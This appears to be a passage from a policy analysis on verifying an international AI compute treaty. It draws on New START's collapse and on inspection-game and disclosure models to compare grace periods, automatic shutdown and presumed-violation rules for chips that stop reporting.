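New START's verification broke down in stages. In March 2020 the United States and Russia paused inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions would keep its inspectors from reaching American sites. The United States denied this. On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, and blamed American support for Ukraine.

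By then inspectors had been absent for almost three years, and three different explanations had been given. The same could happen at a data centre, starting with a real network failure, followed by a dispute over who may enter to repair it, and then an open refusal to report. Even if the network failure were fully proven, it might explain only the first few days of missing data. A treaty could guard against this by setting an end date for each excuse and requiring a new justification for any further delay.

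Russia did not blame its suspension of New START on a technical fault. It promised to stay within the treaty's limits until the treaty expired, and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States called the suspension legally invalid because the treaty allowed withdrawal with three months' notice but had no clause on suspension. In 2023 it responded by withholding most of its own data. From 1 June it stopped sending Russia telemetry and most routine notifications about its missiles and launchers, and it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It described these steps as reversible countermeasures meant to bring Russia back into compliance, and also promised to stay within the limits.

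Neither government resumed the exchange. The State Department later reported that it could no longer confirm whether Russia was within the limit on deployed warheads, although it did not think Russia had gone far above it. This resembles the nuclear inspectors' finding that they are "not able to verify", because the Americans had lost evidence but had no proof of a breach.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections or data exchanges, and the United States had not accepted it when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The expiry ended the duty to exchange telemetry. If Russia now sends no recording of a missile test, it breaks no obligation under New START, so the missing data are not evidence of a violation.

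If a state announces that it is suspending reports from its chips, the other parties do not need to investigate whether a power cut or a broken cable stopped the reports. A repair period would only give the state more time to compute unobserved. The other parties still would not know what the chips were doing, and a promise to stay within the training cap would be no easier to check than Russia's promise about its warheads.

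The American response would also be a poor model for chips. When the United States withheld its telemetry, it penalized Russia but learned nothing more about Russian missiles. If two states both stopped their chip reports, each could spend days wondering whether the other had begun a prohibited training run. A treaty should therefore specify whether a party may suspend reporting, how much notice it must give, and whether its chips must be off before the last report arrives.

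## How each rule rewards or deters deliberate blackouts

A state that wants to cheat is better off with a deliberate blackout, which looks like a fault, than with an open suspension of reports, which the other parties know is a choice. Whether a blackout is worth trying depends largely on the treaty's default rule. A simple model with three quantities can compare the rules.

### A blackout as a gamble

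Let g be the value to a state of computing unobserved during a blackout. Let q be the chance that an investigation exposes the blackout as deliberate, and P the cost of exposure, such as sanctions or the loss of chips. Under a grace period that lets the chips keep running, the state gets g and risks P, so on average a blackout pays when:

g > q × P

If g = 10 and P = 50, in arbitrary units, and investigators expose one blackout in ten, the expected penalty is 5 and the state has a net gain of 5. If they expose three in ten, the expected penalty is 15 and the state has a net loss of 5. The state breaks even when they expose one in five (q = 0.2).

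This assumes that the state keeps its gain even after exposure, which fits a trained AI model because its owners can copy and hide it. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) assumes instead that a state caught violating an arms control agreement suffers the penalty and gains nothing. Cheating then stops being worthwhile at q = g ÷ (g + P), or about 17 per cent with these numbers. The difference between the two thresholds widens as the gain grows. If g were 50, a 50 per cent chance of exposure would deter a state that lost its gain when caught, but a state that kept its gain would still break even if exposure were certain.

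Nobody knows how large g might be. According to an article in the defence and foreign policy publication War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity, but an AI race might offer no comparable basis for restraint if the winner could gain a lasting monopoly. A government that expected one hidden training run to bring such a monopoly might ignore any realistic penalty, so the treaty would have to prevent the run itself.

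### Removing the gain

A shutdown that works reduces g to about zero, because a state that stops its chips' reports also loses the use of the chips. Suppose losing a week of computing at one site sets the state back 1 unit. A state that causes a blackout to cheat is then 1 unit worse off, even if nobody finds out why the reports stopped. The rule works without good investigators or a credible penalty, but only if the lock holds. A state that had secretly defeated the lock would keep its gain of 10.

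Honest states also lose computing time to the shutdown. If a site has a 1 per cent chance of a week-long fault each month, it loses an average of 0.01 weeks a month, which most states would barely notice.

Sabotage is a bigger worry, because a rival that can cut the link can stop the site whenever it likes. Like a cheat, the saboteur weighs its gain against the chance and consequences of exposure. If stopping the site is worth 1 unit to the rival and exposure would set it back 50, a 2 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter it. But if the site is about to finish an important and lawful project, the delay might be worth 10, and the necessary chance rises to 20 per cent, which may be optimistic for covert action across a border. A backup route for the reports would help more than a better investigation, because it would shorten the stoppage and so reduce the saboteur's gain.

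### Making the state prove its innocence

Under the presumed-violation rule, the chips may keep running, but the state incurs the penalty P unless it can prove an innocent cause. Suppose a cheating state can pass off a false explanation 30 per cent of the time. Its expected penalty is 0.7 × 50 = 35, which is 25 more than it gains from the blackout. To profit, it would have to deceive the other parties more than 80 per cent of the time. Under the grace period, it profits whenever investigators expose fewer than 20 per cent of blackouts.

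An honest state pays for every fault it cannot prove. With a 1 per cent monthly fault rate and a 10 per cent chance of failing to rebut the presumption, its expected cost is:

0.01 × 0.10 × 50 = 0.05 a month

This loss hardly matters to a state that values membership at 1 unit a month, but a state that values it at only 0.04 is better off outside the treaty. The loss also grows with the number of sites. A state with 100 sites would expect to lose 5 units a month, so the presumption could discourage the states with the most chips, whose membership matters most.

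Negotiators could reduce the honest state's expected penalty by setting a lower penalty for unexplained silence than for a proven blackout. A penalty of 15 for unexplained silence would lower it to 0.015 a month per site and would still just deter the cheat, whose expected penalty would be 10.5.

| Rule | A cheat's average result from one blackout | An honest state's expected cost per site per month |
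|---|---|---|
| Grace period, chips running, q = 0.1 | Gains 5 | None, if repairs are on time |
| Grace period, chips running, q = 0.3 | Loses 5 | None, if repairs are on time |
| Shutdown that works | Loses 1 | 0.01 |
| Presumed violation, penalty of 50 | Loses 25 | 0.05 |
| Presumed violation, penalty of 15 | Loses 0.5 | 0.015 |

The presumption does much less to deter a state that waits for a real fault, such as a storm that breaks a cable. The state runs the same risk of failing to prove the cause whether or not it uses the outage for forbidden training, so it could take the gain of 10 at no extra risk unless it also had to account for what its chips did. A shutdown deters it either way, because the chips would stop when the storm broke the cable.

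### When silence means the worst

Economists have studied a similar problem with sellers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may leave the box unlabeled, but may not lie on the label. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. A seller who understands this will state the true number, even if it is low.

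Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that any fact the salesman hides is very unfavourable. The result requires that communication is costless and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Grossman's buyers can also tell, because they know that the seller has counted the apples.

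Signed chip reports would fit this model well as long as everything worked. Operators cannot easily forge them, sending them takes almost no effort or money, and the verifier knows that the chip can produce them. If every honest state could always report, a missing report would be as damning as a blank label.

Faults undermine this reasoning, because an honest state may have nothing to send. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts when releasing it would move the share price without harming the business. Dye argued that investors cannot be sure a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with none.

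The apple box shows how much this lets a cheat hide. Suppose every number of apples is equally likely, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the seller doesn't know the number. An unlabelled box might now come from an ignorant seller, so buyers will pay for about 33 apples, and every seller who knows the box holds fewer will leave off the label. If the chance of ignorance is only 1 per cent, buyers will still pay for about nine apples, and sellers who know they have fewer will still leave off the label.

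A second network link would therefore make real silence more incriminating and a presumption against the state fairer, because honest states would need to rebut it less often. But in Dye's model the chance that the manager has no news is fixed, whereas a state can create its own lack of evidence by causing a blackout.

An honest party may also have the evidence but lose too much by revealing it. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) distinguishes proprietary information, whose release could reduce a company's future earnings, from other information, and uses this distinction to explain why managers disclose some verifiable facts and withhold others. A state with secret military work at a data centre that has stopped reporting is in a similar position.

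### What random checks can do

The chance of exposure, q, depends on how often the verifier inspects outages and how often an inspection reveals the true cause. If inspections reveal the cause 60 per cent of the time, the verifier has to inspect more than a third of outages to push q above 0.2. If they reveal it only 15 per cent of the time, inspecting every outage would raise q only to 0.15, so the verifier would do better to improve its methods than to hire more inspectors.

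Researchers analyse such choices with inspection games, mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and a party that may break the rules. According to Avenhaus, the first serious work on these games dates from the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms inspections.

Avenhaus illustrates the basic idea with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, checking one passenger in twenty makes the average cost of riding without a ticket equal to the fare. Munich's actual figures roughly fitted this rule, but habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the checks began. Random checks work only if their targets cannot predict them, and a state that knew which kinds of outage brought inspectors could avoid inspection by staging a different kind.

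False alarms can also undermine compliance. Avenhaus considers an inspector whose only choice is whether to verify, using a test that sometimes accuses an honest state. If every state complied, the checks would produce only false alarms, which harm both sides, so the inspector would prefer to stop checking, and states would then gain by cheating. Full compliance is therefore not an equilibrium in this version of the game, meaning a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. Avenhaus restores compliance by having the inspector always verify, choose how sensitive the test should be, and credibly announce that choice in advance. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) also assumes that the inspector tells the other side the procedure beforehand.

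A verifier of AI chips would face the same temptation, because after fifty outages that all turned out to be caused by broken cables, skipping the next inspection would save money and avoid a quarrel. If states expected the verifier to do this, q would fall and deliberate blackouts would become worthwhile. The treaty should therefore fix the chance of an inspection in advance instead of letting officials decide after each outage whether to inspect.

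Inspectors may also run out of visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over a longer period. Suppose a state plans one blackout in the next 12 months and can count the inspectors' visits, and an inspection in the month of the blackout would certainly expose it. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50, the formula gives the state's expected gain when both sides play optimally.

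| Inspections available in 12 months | The state's expected gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.03 |

With one inspection, the inspector's best plan is to have a 1 in 17 chance of using it in the first month, rising to 1 in 7 when two months remain. If the inspector publicly commits to this random plan, the state complies until the inspection is used. There is a 65 per cent chance that the inspector uses it before the last month, after which the state can cheat safely. The state's entire expected gain of 6.5 comes from this later cheating.

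The draft by Scher and colleagues has the same weakness because it caps challenge inspections at 20 per party per year. Once a state had received all 20, it would risk less by causing a blackout, although resident inspectors might still be at the site. Drafters could fix this by not counting inspections that follow outages toward the cap.

Von Stengel also allows for several violations with different rewards. For example, a state might steal nuclear material in stages and gain most from the theft that completes a bomb. A state that trained a forbidden model over several blackouts would be in a similar position. The inspector's best plan in von Stengel's analysis depends only on how much time and how many inspections are left, so the verifier would not need to know how far the secret training had progressed.

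The speed of an investigation matters as much as its chance of detecting a violation. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses agreements with a "critical time", the longest that a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. At the slower rate used earlier, 10,000 unobserved H100s would reach the draft's training limit in 2.9 days, so the critical time is at most that long. An investigation that always found the truth after a month could still lead to punishment, but it could not prevent the training run.

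### Aarne and Petrie's stability model

The penalty P has so far been a single number. Aarne and Petrie instead ask whether a state would risk collapsing the whole agreement and restarting an AI race. Their model has two rival powers, and if one secretly breaks the agreement and the other finds out, both abandon it. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and give both losing the race and a catastrophe that ruins both sides a value of 0. Three other quantities decide the outcome:

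- U(W), the value of winning the race, compared with cooperation
- P(doom), the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe
- P(W|D), the chance that the first side to defect wins if there is no catastrophe

The agreement is stable when defection is worth less on average than cooperation:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperation and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10 per cent. The agreement is then stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. They think fast detection could keep the defector's chance below that level.

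The 10 per cent figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie reason that the risk would be higher without international coordination. Their value of 1.5 for U(W) is less secure. They acknowledge that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount.

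| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

In the last row, a state would rather race than cooperate even if defecting first gave it no advantage and it had only a 50 per cent chance of winning. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, this happens whenever winning is worth more than about 2.2 times as much as cooperation. The result depends heavily on how much the two governments value winning relative to cooperation.

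If the chance of catastrophe is high enough, defection is irrational even for a state that is sure to win if no catastrophe occurs. Aarne and Petrie print the threshold as 1 ÷ U(W), but their own inequality gives 1 − 1 ÷ U(W). If U(W), the value of winning, is 1.5, the correct threshold is a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe, not the printed formula's 67 per cent. The error does not affect the 74 per cent result.

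In the model, blackouts affect the first defector's chance of winning. A long grace period in which the chips keep running raises that chance by giving a cheating state a head start. Shutting the chips down removes the head start if the shutdown works. But Aarne and Petrie think the risk that one state has secretly found a way around the shutdown could make an agreement based on enforced rules less stable than one based on verification alone.

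The model has no false alarms, so it leaves out the main danger of treating silence as defection. Suppose a state has 100 sites, each with a 1 per cent chance of a fault each month, and cannot prove the cause of 10 per cent of faults. If one unexplained outage were enough to end the agreement, the agreement would have a 70 per cent chance of ending within a year, even if nobody cheated. Aarne and Petrie note that states can in practice commit a range of suspicious acts, including refusing a single inspection. An unexplained silence falls within that range, and a treaty needs milder responses than ending the agreement.

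They also warn that a state could smuggle chips to a secret data centre and claim that they were "lost in transit", creating a permanent blackout. A repair period would be useless because there would be nothing to repair, and the chance of exposure would probably fall as evidence became harder to find. Presuming a violation would be very harsh on a state that really had lost a shipment, since it would struggle to prove that nobody was using the chips. Refusing to license the missing chips would avoid both problems, provided nobody could bypass the licensing lock.

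### When proof is too dangerous to give

A treaty could raise q by giving inspectors more access, but some states would refuse to join on those terms. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side could use what it learns to win a war or an arms race. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two states will not reach an agreement.

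In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state monitors another that might build weapons. The monitored state can cheat secretly while inspectors are present, or it can shut them out and build weapons openly. The model treats shutting them out as a visible choice, which brings immediate punishment but stops the inspectors from learning any more. A deliberate blackout gives the state a third option, because it can shut out the monitors and blame a fault. The punishment then comes late or not at all, unless the treaty has a rule for chips that stop reporting.

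Their basic model has no false accusations. They note that a modest rate would not change the results much, but agreements become harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. Presuming that a blackout is a violation would raise that rate, since it penalises honest states that cannot prove a blackout was a fault.

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to show how observers can misread a refusal. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because he feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow him. They reject the common explanation that he kept his weapons programmes ambiguous to deter Iran. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam, so inspectors who investigated it could learn how to reach him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took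 Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, even though some intelligence analysts suggested that the regime might be worried about its own security.

In the blackout model, an honest state will refuse access if its secrets are worth more to it than the penalty. With a penalty of 50, a state whose secrets are worth 60 refuses, and so does a cheat that expects inspectors to find its forbidden model. With a penalty of 70, the honest state would allow access, but it might never have joined a treaty with such a rule. If it did allow access, it would lose secrets worth 60 in each outage. At a 1 per cent monthly fault rate, its expected loss would be 0.6 a month, twelve times the expected loss from the presumption itself.

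Narrower inspections can satisfy both conditions. During talks on the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept such inspections on its own territory. The two sides eventually agreed on less access. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman point out that the Soviets could still have hidden some violations, but the monitoring was good enough for both governments.

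Petrie and colleagues designed flexHEG with a similar aim, but it protects secrets least well during a blackout. The chip cannot send its limited claims then, so the verifier may want to inspect the building instead.

### Combining the rules

A treaty could require chips that stop reporting to go idle at once, without accusing anyone. The verifier would use a separate meter to confirm that they were off, and the operator would have time to repair the reporting link. The other parties would presume a breach only if the state refused access or the outages kept happening.

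This would remove most of the gain. Suppose the chips run for an hour into a blackout before they stop. At the slower rate, 10,000 H100s need about 70 hours to reach the draft's training limit, so each blackout would provide about a seventieth of a prohibited run. If the gain shrank in proportion, it would fall from 10 to about 0.14, and a 0.3 per cent chance of exposure would deter the blackout. The last hour of a nearly finished run would be worth much more than this average, so the verifier would still have to add up the hours across blackouts.

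The penalty could shrink as well. If cheats fail to explain themselves 70 per cent of the time, a rule that presumes a violation but leaves the chips running needs a penalty of just over 14 to deter a gain of 10. If the gain were 0.14, a penalty of just over 0.2 would be enough. Honest states that could not prove a fault would then face a much smaller penalty, and a state with military secrets could refuse access, accept that penalty and leave its chips off until the reports resumed.

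The treaty should limit repeated outages site by site, while keeping a single national allowance for unobserved hours. If a site has a 1 per cent chance of an outage each month, the chance of more than three in a year is about 1 in 200,000, so an honest site would rarely exceed a limit of three. But an honest state with 100 such sites would expect 12 outages a year in total and would almost certainly exceed a national limit of three.

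Twelve accidental outages of an hour each would allow 12 hours of unobserved computing a year. That is well below the 70 hours needed to train a new model, but more than the seven needed to reach the draft's limit for further training of an existing one. If the chips stopped computing within ten minutes of the start of each outage, the total would be at most two hours.

A rival could also exploit the rule on repeated outages by cutting the link to a site four times in one year. The victim would then be presumed guilty as well as shut down. A safer rule would respond to repeated outages with an inspection and presume a breach only if the state refused the inspection. But a rival might then cause outages to get inspectors into the building. Under the draft agreement, the Coalition Technical Body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered, so either could learn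 a lot from an inspection of the other. After an outage, inspectors should therefore have access only to the broken equipment, the power supply and the chips that stopped reporting.

| Rule | Who stands to lose most | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period, chips running | The other parties, if investigations seldom find the cause | The expected penalty exceeds the gain from a blackout |
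| Automatic shutdown | Operators, their customers and states whose links a rival can cut | The chips really stop |
| Presumed violation | Honest states that lack proof or cannot safely show it | Honest states can prove a fault far more often than cheats can fake one |
| Combined rule | Operators during long repairs, and states with poor networks or secrets at the site | The verifier can confirm that the chips are off without their reports |

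The combined rule would be dangerous if a state secretly defeated both the lock and the power meter. The state could then compute throughout a long repair while the treaty protected it from accusation. It would get the full gain of 10 or more and have more time than an ordinary grace period allows. The verifier should therefore make random visits during long repairs, even when the meter reads zero.

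Penalties could fail too, especially against a state that can veto them. If P were zero, a cheating state would gain 10 from a blackout under either the grace period or the presumed violation. Under the combined rule, it would gain 0.14 from the first hour and lose 1 from a week without its chips. The loss applies only if the state cannot also veto the shutdown or sign new licences for its own chips.
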